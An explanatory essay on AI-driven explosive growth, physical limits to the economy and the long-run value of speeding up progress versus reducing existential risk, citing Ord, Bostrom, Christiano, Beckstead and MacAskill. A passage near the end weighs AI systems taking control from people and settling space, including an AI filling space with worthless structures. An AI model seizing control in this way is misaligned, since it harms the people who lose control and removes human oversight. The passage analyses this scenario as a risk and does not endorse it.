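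Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the assumption that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main thing holding technology back. If experiments or equipment matter more, adding AI researchers might also speed up research much less than we would expect from their number. Binder's one-year doubling doesn't depend on faster research, because his economy grows by copying what already exists.

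### How sensitive are the models?

Samuel Hammond's essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that Erdil and Besiroglu's models assume their conclusion. Growth eventually fades if returns to investment are slightly below 1, but output accelerates toward infinity if they are slightly above 1. Hammond calls this a knife edge, and he doubts that r would stay at 0.32 as research expanded. He also argues that increasing returns in one firm or city don't necessarily imply increasing returns for a whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that reinvests its profits may keep getting more efficient until people tire of pizza, and what it has learned may not help anyone make hamburgers.

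Whether β + r is slightly above or below 1 matters little, because the Earth's limits are only about 13 doublings away. Suppose growth starts at 100% a year. After 13 doublings, it will be about 64% if β + r is 0.95 and about 157% if the sum is 1.05. The economy reaches the limit within a couple of decades either way. If the sum is 0.7, growth will fall to about 7% after 13 doublings, and reaching the limit will take much longer. Hammond's objection therefore succeeds only if β + r is far below 1, and nobody has measured these returns in an automated economy.

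Hammond also argues that growth needs consumers. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun demand, profits would collapse, and the world would fill with unused capital, like China's empty cities. He expects AI to raise growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that rival states could build factories to win an arms race, and that people could want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. Explosive growth can therefore continue without ordinary consumers, but only if whoever controls the machines has another reason to keep expanding.

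### Would governments allow it?

Governments could slow growth by limiting large AI training runs or by requiring people to supervise work in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because they would have to hold across most of the world for decades while the rewards for breaking them kept rising. Training costs also fall as software improves, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. They point out that during the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled both out, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

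They admit that no technology has offered gains this large before, so history is weak evidence. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Binder's later work shows how fast an automated economy could grow, but not whether AI will automate everything or whether owners will reinvest most of the output. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

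### Signs of acceleration in 2026

So far, growth statistics show nothing like an explosion. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 20 times as long as a doubling takes in Binder's automated economy. American growth remains near its long-run rate of 2% a year. At its 2025 growth rate, world energy demand would take about 54 years to double.

Statistics could miss some of AI's benefits, as they did with earlier information technology, but an error as small as the one estimated for free online content couldn't hide a tenfold acceleration in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting this content would have raised American growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

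Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling output every six months. At that pace, production would pass ten million a year by about 2030. But Epoch AI warns that the trend is unreliable because production is still so small. Makers of robotic arms, a much more established product, produced 570,000 in 2025 and were doubling output only every eight years.

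The lack of an acceleration is little evidence against the models, because they apply only once machines can do nearly all work. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI wasn't close to that point and that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. He also noted that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

### A ceiling within a lifetime

Suppose AI became capable of all human work in 2050. If energy use then doubled in four years, again in two, and every year after that, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 2067. People now in their twenties would be in their sixties. If energy use instead grew 2% a year, reaching that limit would take more than four centuries.

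If the economy doubled every year, raising the limit a thousandfold would delay reaching it by only ten years, so the exact height of the limit would matter even less than it does at 2% growth. Uncertainty about when machines will be able to do nearly all work would then affect the estimated date of reaching the limit at least as much as uncertainty about physics.

People would also have little time to react. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would take the Earth from about 1 K of warming to the boiling point of water in about seven years. Governments would have to agree to stop energy use on Earth from growing before most people noticed any warming from it. If total output kept doubling after that, industry in space would have to match the Earth's whole economy within a year.

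Some people might not benefit even if the economy grew enormously. Pueyo warns that if online services boomed while food and other essentials stayed scarce, the essentials could become too expensive for people with a tiny share of total income. Binder expects that machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation, which would take more than ten times today's physical output. But he fears that governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose taxes and military service they no longer needed. A country that automated two years before its rivals could have four times their output.

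## If there is a ceiling, how much is gained by reaching it sooner?

Full automation might bring the economy to the Earth's physical limits within decades, whereas growth of 2% a year would take centuries. That difference would be enormous for people alive now. How much it matters over humanity's whole future depends partly on how that future ends. Faster progress might bring the end closer, which would change the answer, but suppose for now that the end comes on a date that progress doesn't alter, such as the day the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. The gain from reaching the ceiling sooner is then the extra area under humanity's trajectory between today and that date.

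### Moving the whole curve earlier

An advancement shifts the whole trajectory earlier, so that humanity reaches every later stage sooner, say by a year. Forethought compares this to moving civilisation's internal clock forward. All kinds of progress have to speed up together, because areas that lagged behind would probably hold the others back. The faster progress can be brief, as long as the lead it creates lasts.

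Suppose humanity's future lasts five periods. Value rises to a ceiling of 10 by the fourth period and would have stayed there if humanity had lasted longer. The table shows what happens if people advance progress by one period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without the advancement | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Value with the advancement | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 39 |
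| Gain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The total gain of 9 equals the final value minus the present one. Ord shows that this holds for a curve of any shape by cutting the area under it into three pieces. For an advancement of one year, the pieces are:

- A, the coming year
- B, everything from then until the end date
- C, the year that would have followed if humanity had survived the end date

Without the advancement, humanity gets A and B. With it, humanity skips A, lives through B a year early and is a year further along the curve when the end comes, so it gets B and C. Since B is part of both futures, the gain is C minus A. Each of these is a strip one year wide and about as tall as the curve at that point, so:

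gain ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced

The approximation is good as long as value changes slowly. If value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimated size of each strip is within 5% of its true size for advancements of up to a year.

The length of the future doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a thousand more periods at the ceiling to the table would leave the gain at 9, because both curves are at 10 from the fourth period onwards.

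The formula also implies that an advancement adds nothing to the total value of the future if the last years are only as good as the present one, and reduces it if they are worse. The total could fall if civilisation declined as the stars burned out and the advancement brought the decline forward too. Ord points out that the best advancement would last until value peaked and then disappear, so that humanity reached its full size sooner but its long decline stayed on its original schedule. This would happen automatically if the stars alone determined when the decline began.

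A delay has the opposite effect. If all progress stopped for a year and then resumed where it had left off, humanity would spend an extra year at today's level and one fewer year at the final level.

### Speeding up the whole climb

A speed-up permanently increases the pace of progress, so the lead over the original path keeps growing. Ord's example is a better way of organising society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

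A speed-up squeezes the original curve into a shorter time without changing its average height. If progress is 1% faster, humanity completes the whole of its original trajectory with about 1% of its time left over, and it spends that time at roughly the final level. Each of those extra years has the final value rather than the average one, so:

gain ≈ (final value − average value) × share of the future gained × length of the future

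If progress speeds up by a factor of γ, the share gained is 1 − 1/γ. For a 1% speed-up (γ = 1.01), that is 0.99%.

This gain seems to grow with the length of the future. Suppose annual value rises in a straight line from 1 to 1,000 over a million years. The average is about 500, and a 1% speed-up saves about 9,900 years, so the gain is about 5 million units, or 1% of the total value of the future.

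Now suppose value rises from 1 to 1,000 in the first thousand years and stays there for the other 999,000. The average is then 999.5, only half a unit below the final value, so the same speed-up gains about 5,000 units. That is about a thousandth of the earlier gain, although this future contains nearly twice as much value.

On a plateau, the length of the future cancels out. The gap between the final and average values shrinks in proportion as the plateau gets longer, which leaves:

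gain = (value at the ceiling − average value during the climb) × years saved on the climb

In the example, the climb takes 990 years instead of 1,000, and each of the ten years saved is worth about 500 units more on the plateau than it was during the climb. With a ceiling, permanently faster growth only brings the plateau sooner, so the gain would be the same if the plateau lasted a billion years. That gain is only about half of what an advancement of ten years would bring, because the speed-up builds its lead gradually.

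### A ceiling a million times higher

Suppose output can rise at most a millionfold, value is proportional to output, and humanity lasts a billion years. The economy reaches the ceiling after about 698 years at 2% growth and about 352 years at 4%, or roughly 345 years sooner.

Without a ceiling, the faster economy would be about 765,000 times as large as the slower one by year 698, but with a ceiling the two are the same size from then on.

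If today's value per year is 1, the average during the slower climb is only about 72,000, because exponential growth adds most of its output near the end. The gain from growing at 4% is therefore:

(1,000,000 − 72,000) × 345 ≈ 320 million

This equals 320 years at the ceiling, or about one part in 3 million of a billion-year future. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| Growth until the ceiling | Years to reach it | Gain over 2% growth, in years at the ceiling | Share of a billion-year future |
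|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 698 | – | – |
| 3% a year | 467 | 214 | 1 part in 4.7 million |
| 4% a year | 352 | 320 | 1 part in 3.1 million |
| 30% a year | 53 | 598 | 1 part in 1.7 million |
| Doubling every year | 20 | 629 | 1 part in 1.6 million |
| Immediate jump to the ceiling | 0 | 647 | 1 part in 1.5 million |

Raising growth from 2% to 4% achieves half of the maximum possible gain from faster growth, and explosive growth achieves nearly all of it. If humanity lasted only a million years, these gains would be the same in absolute terms but a thousand times larger as a share of the future's value. Even then, an immediate jump to the ceiling would add less than 0.1%.

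Although these shares are tiny, the gains are large in absolute terms. In this example, 320 years at the ceiling are worth as much as 320 million years at the present level.

That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that value is proportional to output. Suppose instead that the population stays constant and that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, starting from zero at subsistence. If today's average income is 20 times subsistence, as Hanson supposes, life at the ceiling is only 5.6 times as good as it is now. Growing at 4% rather than 2% then gains the equivalent of about 800 years at today's level, instead of 320 million. The gain's share of the future's total value falls much less, from about one part in 3 million to one part in 7 million. We can therefore be much more confident that the gain is a small part of a long future than about how large it is in absolute terms.

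### Would it have happened anyway?

The example assumes that the economy would otherwise have grown at 2% all the way to the ceiling. Ord doubts that this is usually the right comparison. If a permanent speed-up is possible, someone will probably cause it eventually, so people who cause it now only make it happen earlier.

For instance, suppose that growth would have risen from 2% to 4% in 50 years anyway, and someone finds a way to make it happen today. Output in 50 years would have been 2.7 times its present level, and at 4% it reaches that level in about 25 years. From then on, the economy stays about 25 years ahead of where it would have been, so this advancement brings the ceiling forward by about 25 years rather than 345.

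Ord thinks the invention of farming was a speed-up of this kind, since farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it hadn't started where and when it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once and may mainly have sped up progress, so Ord accepts that some speed-ups may depend on particular people or events. But he doesn't expect historians to be able to identify a 1% speed-up in such a noisy record.

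Exponential growth might be the result of many small speed-ups. Ord shows that if value was rising in a straight line and progress then sped up by 1% every year, value would grow exponentially. If growth does work this way, one more small speed-up is especially likely to be one that would have happened later anyway.

### Christiano's argument and Ord's reply

Some writers conclude that the speed of progress hardly matters in the long run. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argued that faster progress gets people to the same place sooner, so it doesn't make the world much better unless someone is in a hurry. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *speeding up development* describes this side of the debate as the view that "where we end up" matters more than "how fast we get there".

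*On progress and prosperity* (Christiano 2014) responds to the most common argument for speeding up progress, which is that economic, technological and social progress have accompanied great improvements in people's lives, so more progress should make the future better. Christiano explains this link by noting that better technology improves lives at the time and also helps people develop still better technology later. The second effect disappears once progress reaches its limits, which must happen long before humanity's history is over, as Hanson's calculation about atoms suggests. Christiano concludes that our distant descendants will live in a world where progress has done nearly all it can, whether or not it was faster in our time.

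Christiano illustrates this by imagining that someone magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have had a much better 19th century, but in the long run the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

He still thinks progress matters to people alive today. He believes most people underestimate how much growth and technology improve lives, and that the usual argument for progress is right for anyone who cares only about the next century, or perhaps the next five, so he finds it painful to argue against progress.

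Christiano also considers a case where speed would matter far more, in which progress stops on a particular date, such as 2100, and the level reached by then determines the rest of the future. If value were growing by 2% a year at the time, being one year further ahead would add about 2% to the value of a billion-year future, whereas reaching a fixed ceiling a year sooner adds only about a billionth. He finds this case implausible because almost anything that could end progress depends on what people do rather than on the calendar. A physical ceiling fits his view, since people would reach it sooner if they grew faster.

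Ord replies that an advancement can still be valuable if there is a plateau. If civilisation has spread to billions of billions of worlds by the time it reaches its final level, one more year at that level is worth an enormous amount. He thinks the plateau argument shows only that actions whose value grows with the length of the future, such as preventing extinction, may be even more important, because an advancement's value doesn't grow in that way. He also thinks we can't take a plateau for granted, mainly because humanity may not survive long enough to reach one.

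Christiano and Ord don't disagree about the arithmetic. In 2014, one of Christiano's readers made much the same point as Ord, that skipping a year of the 21st century gives people one more year in the final state. Another commenter agreed but replied that most of our effect on the long run would still come from small changes in the chance of having a long future at all.

Christiano and Ord disagree partly because Christiano writes mainly about quality of life, which might stop improving fairly soon, while Ord is concerned with the total value of each year, which could keep rising for much longer if the population did. The rest of the disagreement is about what to compare the gain with. Gaining an extra year at the ceiling may do far more good than anything else a person could do for people alive now, and still be worth a tiny fraction of what would be lost if humanity died out. For someone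 choosing between research that speeds up growth and an ordinary charity, the absolute gain is what matters.

### How high is the ceiling?

In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill made the same calculation for a world that reaches its 2030 level of progress a year early, in 2029. They assumed that humanity's end date stays fixed and found that the benefit is the value of the last year minus the value of the first.

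They consider two scenarios. If the population stays about the same size and people's capacity for happiness doesn't grow much, wellbeing should level off within a few thousand years, and the benefit of getting there sooner is fairly modest. If people settle space or greatly increase their capacity for wellbeing, the benefit could be vast. They imagine 10¹⁷ people at the end of civilisation whose lives are ten times as good as ours, and calculate that one extra year in that state would be worth more than a hundred thousand times all the value in the lives of everyone alive today. That estimate is cautious, since the ratio is about 1.7 million if 8 billion people live for 73 years each.

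The revised version of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) no longer has a section on progress. Its argument relies on states of the world that last for a very long time once they begin, such as human extinction or permanent rule by an AI, and on actions that change which of them comes about. Reaching the same ceiling sooner doesn't change which of them comes about.

The revised paper estimates how many people could live in different futures, and these estimates let us calculate the value of a year's advancement in each. The table counts all lives as equally good and uses a figure of about 10 billion people living per century now.

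| Future | Lives per century | Length of future (years) | Extra lives from a one-year advancement | Share of all future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 1 million | about none | about none |
| People settle the solar system | 10¹⁹ | 10 billion | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10 billion |
| People settle the Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10 trillion | 10²³ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Digital minds settle the Milky Way | 10³⁴ | 10 trillion | 10³² | 1 in 10 trillion |

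An extra year is worth more in absolute terms to a larger civilisation, but it tends to be a smaller share of the total value, because the estimates assume that larger civilisations also last longer. On Earth, with a stable population, reaching the ceiling sooner adds no lives, so its long-run benefit has to come from making lives better.

Settling the galaxy would take at least 100,000 years, so an advancement made today would have to last that long to have its full effect. It could disappear before then if civilisations on different worlds drifted apart, or if some later obstacle held everyone up until a certain date. By Ord's formula for temporary advancements, its value would then depend on the level humanity had reached when the advancement ended, rather than on the level at the ceiling.

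### How much progress can one person advance?

Ord suggests that advancing progress by a full year might take as much effort as everyone alive working for a year, and he expects even very good opportunities to advance it by only days.

If his guess is right, a year of one average person's work advances progress by about four thousandths of a second. If the ceiling is a million times higher than today's output and value is proportional to output, that advance is worth as much as a million years of life at today's average level. If wellbeing instead rises with the logarithm of income, it is worth about four and a half years. Both figures leave out any good the work does along the way. They are also averages, and people who do research or remove an obstacle holding many others back could have a much larger effect.

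## How much depends on whether the ceiling is reached, and on what is done there?

Humanity would lose one year at the ceiling by arriving a year late, but the whole plateau by dying out on the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these losses in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper that first argues for speed but concludes that safety matters more.

### The cost of a second's delay

Bostrom estimated how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. He made one estimate for people with biological bodies and another for simulated people running on computers powered by the stars.

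| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| What each star supports | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁴² operations a second |
| Computing needed per person | – | 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| People alive at any time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁹ |

Bostrom's last row treats a century as one lifetime and rounds up. The computing estimate is well within Landauer's limit, which would allow a star like the Sun to power 10⁴² operations a second at room temperature even if each operation erased a thousand bits.

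On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least a hundred trillion lives. Bostrom assumed that the lives would be worth living and that creating more of them is good. He remarked that, for a utilitarian, few other causes could do as much good, so technological progress seems extremely urgent.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom then pointed out that humanity might never settle the supercluster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians should therefore put safety ahead of speed.

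He gave the result without the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose humanity has a chance p of surviving to enjoy a plateau of T years, and every year on the plateau is equally valuable. A plan would raise the chance by one percentage point but delay the start of the plateau by D years. The plan breaks even when:

(p + 0.01) × (T − D) = p × T

This gives D = 0.01T/(p + 0.01). If the plan makes survival certain, D is 1% of T, or 10 million years for a plateau of a billion years. If the plan raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, D is about 12 million years. Delay matters less in the second case because humanity is less likely to survive to be affected by it.

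This calculation leaves out losses other than time, such as the galaxies that move out of reach as the universe expands. Ord estimates that a delay of 10 million years would lose about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies. If delay caused no other loss, one percentage point would be worth about 50 million years. Pablo (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on astronomical waste, reports a looser argument from Christiano. Because the universe is about 10 billion years old, Christiano wouldn't expect its natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of the future's value each year. One percentage point would then be worth about 100 million years, and Bostrom's figure is lower than both of these estimates.

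The length of the plateau is much more questionable. A reader of the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that even a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per century would make surviving for 10 billion years practically impossible. The table shows what one percentage point is worth if the risk never falls, assuming that humanity would otherwise be nearly certain to survive the present danger.

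| Lasting risk of catastrophe per century | Average length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 10% | about 1,000 years | about 10 years |

Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is temporary. Someone who expects a 10% risk of catastrophe in every century forever should care much less about reducing today's risk, because another catastrophe would probably follow before long.

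### Survival on Ord's curve

Ord reaches a similar result with his trajectory. He imagines that an existential catastrophe might happen now and leave a future worth roughly nothing. If people multiply the chance of avoiding it by γ, then:

gain = (γ − 1) × average value per year × length of the future

For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes γ equal to 81/80, or 1.0125, so the expected value of the future rises by 1.25%. If a catastrophe left a tenth of the value instead of nothing, the gain would be a tenth smaller.

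The value of survival depends on the length of the future as well as the height of the curve, while the value of an advancement depends only on the height. If humanity spends nearly all its time on a plateau far above today's level, the height cancels out, and a one-year advancement is worth the same as multiplying the chance of survival by 1 + 1/T, where T is the length of the future in years. If the future lasts a million years, that is a relative increase of one in a million.

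This result depends on the shape of the curve, and so on the physical limits. Suppose value per year kept growing with the cube of time, as resources would in an expanding sphere. The final value would then be four times the average, and a one-year advancement would be as good as raising the chance of survival by four parts in a million. If value instead grew by 2% a year until the end, the advancement would be as good as raising the chance of survival by a fiftieth. Speeding up growth could then seriously compete with improving safety, but 2% growth in value for a million years seems very unlikely, for the reasons Hanson and Karnofsky give.

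### Changes other than survival

Bostrom's argument also supports other ways of improving the future. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepts that the future could be astronomically valuable but rejects the inference that we should therefore focus on existential risk, because anything that permanently made the future slightly better would also be enormously valuable. In his doctoral thesis, Beckstead (2013) explains that an existential risk of x% reduces the expected value of the future by x%, but that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might raise it by some fraction. He counts even a one-millionth increase as significant.

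Beckstead distinguishes three classes of benefit. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child's better life is a proximate benefit. The child may also grow up to be more productive and help the economy develop slightly faster, which is a benefit from speeding up development. A trajectory change affects the course of civilisation rather than its pace. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and saving a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller one.

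Beckstead's argument can also appeal to people who see no value in creating extra lives. They may think extinction does the future no harm, but few of them would accept using up resources now and leaving people centuries later much worse off. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead argues that improving the lives of a hundred times as many future people is a hundred times as important, so if enough people will live in the far future, improving their lives matters far more than any short-term benefit, whether or not their existence is good. Some philosophers reject this scaling because they think each additional life matters less when many people already exist.

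Bostrom replied to Beckstead by e-mail that a civilisation permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" has already suffered an existential catastrophe, so his principle covers many trajectory changes. He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and suggested that many good civilisations might gradually converge on the best path. He accepted that people need a more complicated calculation if futures vary smoothly between those extremes. Beckstead agrees that this is a key question, but says the size of the future alone can't establish that survival matters more than other trajectory changes unless we can be highly confident of such convergence.

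Bostrom's estimates suggest how widely outcomes at the ceiling could vary. The supercluster he considers has room for 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. If a civilisation settled all of it but refused on principle to simulate anyone, its people might be very happy, but it would contain almost none of the lives it could have supported. It seems odd to call this a catastrophe, but if simulated lives matter as much as ours, it's also hard to claim that such a future came close to the best one.

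### Gains and enhancements

Ord has a formula for each of two kinds of permanent improvement. A gain adds the same amount of value to every year:

gain in total value = added value per year × length of the future

A permanent improvement in the welfare of animals on Earth could be a gain, since the improvement would stay the same size even if people settled other planets. Saving a species or a work of art could be another, if the value of what is saved is proportional to how long it lasts.

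An enhancement makes every year better by the same proportion. If it multiplies value by γ, its formula is:

gain in total value = (γ − 1) × average value per year × length of the future

This is the same formula as for survival. Teaching people better values might be an enhancement if this led them to make better decisions on every world they settled. The table compares the formulas for three futures that reach a plateau almost immediately, with value today set at 1 per year.

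| Change | Ceiling of 1,000 for 1 million years | Ceiling of 1,000 for 1 billion years | Ceiling of 1 million for 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement | 999 | 999 | 1 million |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | 10,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1% enhancement | 10 million | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1% higher chance of survival | 10 million | 10 billion | 10 billion |

Ord compares actions by the percentage by which each improves the future. For an advancement, this is the time it brings forward as a share of humanity's lifespan. For a gain, it depends on the value added relative to the value of an average year. An improvement that adds 0.01 to a plateau of 1,000 makes the future only 0.001% better, even if it looks impressive today.

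### Would the improvement last?

A lasting improvement, like a speed-up, counts in full only if it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Beckstead notes that someone else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison hadn't, so Edison mostly brought it forward. Ord thinks the same problem affects many proposed gains and enhancements. Preventing extinction avoids this problem because nobody would be left to repair the damage.

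Improvements can also wear off. Beckstead admits that future people could usually solve a problem themselves. But he thinks they might not, because their values may have changed so that they no longer see a problem, or because they may have inherited a standard that is too expensive to replace, such as the QWERTY keyboard. On a larger scale, he thinks the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution could easily have gone differently, and both still influence how people live.

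Those examples have lasted for centuries or a couple of millennia, almost nothing compared with a billion years. But a change doesn't have to last for the whole future to matter more than an advancement. If a 1% enhancement were still working when humanity reached the ceiling, it would need to last only another 100 years to be worth as much as reaching the ceiling a year sooner. And if a 1% enhancement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting through a billion-year plateau, its expected value would equal that of 10,000 years at the ceiling.

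These calculations assume that people can tell in advance which changes are improvements. Beckstead concedes that nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life. If an act is as likely to make the far future 1% worse as 1% better, its expected effect on the far future is zero, however long its effects last. This uncertainty weakens the case for many small trajectory changes much more than the case for preventing extinction.

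Ord thinks enhancements are most plausible if there will be a lock-in, a point after which the values that guide humanity stop changing. Better values before then could have effects that last as long as humanity does. A lock-in would also make mistakes permanent, so people's purposes when they reach the ceiling might matter more than the ceiling itself.

### How good would a surviving future be?

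The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people have focused too much on survival. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future worth roughly zero, from Flourishing, how good the future would be if we did avoid it. He measures Flourishing as a share of the value of the best feasible future. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell 2025) approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying the two.

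MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

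Catastrophe is a bigger problem than poor futures if Surviving is lower than Flourishing, a smaller one if Surviving is higher, and the same size if the two percentages are equal. Someone who thought that nearly any surviving civilisation would be excellent might put Flourishing at 90%. With Surviving at 80%, catastrophe would be the bigger problem by a factor of 2.25. The figures MacAskill and Trammell consider make the loss from poor futures between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large as the loss from catastrophe, and their own estimate is around 100 times.

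Their definition of the best feasible future makes these numbers very sensitive to unlikely outcomes. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of a person's expectations, so she sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. Suppose she thinks nearly all surviving futures are about equally good, but gives slightly more than a 1 in 10,000 chance to one that is a thousand times better. She must then put Flourishing at about 0.1%, even though she expects a future that most people would call wonderful. MacAskill accepts that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible. But a shortfall this large depends on a theory of value in which something can be a thousand times better than wonderful, and many people don't hold such a theory.

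MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and Flourishing of 1%. If somebody's efforts prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. Expected Flourishing is then 1.9% rather than 10%, so saving that world is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

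MacAskill and Trammell made up the numbers in this example, so it shows only how strong the effect could be. They also mention that the effect might go the other way, because extremely efficient software may make AI more dangerous but could also let the same computers produce much more value if people survive. These comparisons measure only how much value is at stake, and MacAskill thinks the quality of a surviving future may be harder to influence than the chance of survival.

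### Would someone else reach the ceiling?

If humanity died out, the stars would still be there for others to use. Bruce Tonn's *Futures Sustainability* (2007) considers whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and do better. It identifies three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction, that new intelligent life evolves if they don't, and that this new life then avoids its own extinction. Human extinction would improve the odds of lasting intelligent life only if the product of the last two exceeded the first. If humans had an 80% chance of lasting, and a new species had a 50% chance of evolving and then an 80% chance of lasting, the product would be 40%. Humans would have the better chance, but the loss from their extinction would be only half as large as Bostrom's argument implies.

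MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. They put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe, if no intelligent life from Earth did, at about 50%. If both chances are 50%, and a new civilisation on Earth would go on to settle space, there is a 25% chance that the resources there would go unused after human extinction. If the successors would use them as well as people would, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 2.5 million years instead of 10 million. Even if a successor were 99% certain, the same reduction would justify a delay of 100,000 years.

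Replacement therefore greatly reduces Bostrom's figure without reversing his conclusion, as long as the danger from other catastrophes is small. How people die out also matters. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave other animals to evolve, whereas a catastrophe that destroyed all complex life might not leave enough time for it to evolve again before the Earth became uninhabitable.

The same objection is harder to answer for AI. A system that could take control from people might also be able to settle the galaxy, so the ceiling could still be reached after human civilisation ended. A commenter on Beckstead's Global Priorities Project essay argued that the most likely so-called extinction was replacement by AIs with their own plans for settling space. On that view, preventing an AI takeover changes the direction of the future rather than ensuring that there is one.

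Whether the takeover would be a loss depends on how good the AI's civilisation would be. Beckstead's definition of humanity includes any valuable successors, so he wouldn't count it as a loss merely because the successors weren't human. If the AI's future would be worth a fraction w of the human one, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million × (1 − w) years, instead of Bostrom's 10 million. That is a million years if w is 0.9. If w is 1, the reduction is worth nothing in the long run, although the people who lost control or died would still have been terribly harmed. If the AI created great suffering, w would be negative and the delay would be longer than Bostrom's.

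Few people who worry about AI takeover think w is close to 1. MacAskill and Trammell think that, from many moral perspectives, a future after AI takeover is very unlikely to have exactly zero value, but they also describe how it could be worse than nothing. If an AI filled space with worthless structures and kept out aliens who would have made good use of it, the universe would have been better off without intelligent life from Earth. We could estimate an AI civilisation's energy use much more easily than w, which depends on whether its members were conscious and, if so, what their lives were like.

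## What if faster progress also brings the end closer?

The gain from reaching the ceiling a year sooner depends on an extra year at the end of humanity's trajectory. If faster progress also brings the end forward, there is no extra year. Ord made this argument in his 2024 essay for Forethought, and he thinks discussions of progress hardly ever consider it.

### A year skipped and never replaced

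If a technology is so destructive that humanity dies out soon after inventing it, advancing all progress by a year brings both the invention and the extinction forward by a year. Humanity goes through the same stages as before, but spends one year less at its present level.

With a fixed end date, an advancement replaces the coming year (A) with an extra year at the end (C). If the end date moves, C never happens, so humanity simply loses A:

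change in total value ≈ −(present value per year) × years advanced

The table applies this to the five-period example from before.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Advancement, fixed end date | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 39 |
| Advancement, moving end date | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

Everyone in the first three periods is better off, and the whole loss falls on the fifth. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

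He thinks economists have missed this because their models usually let progress continue forever, so reaching each stage earlier always leaves time for further stages. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which later investors always fund earlier investors' returns and the debt never falls due. Many models also discount later wellbeing, which can preserve the case for faster progress, but only by giving less weight to the people who bear the loss.

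A permanent speed-up can do much more damage. If progress is γ times as fast and the end comes at a particular stage of the trajectory, the whole curve fits into a shorter time:

loss ≈ (1 − 1/γ) × average value per year × length of the future

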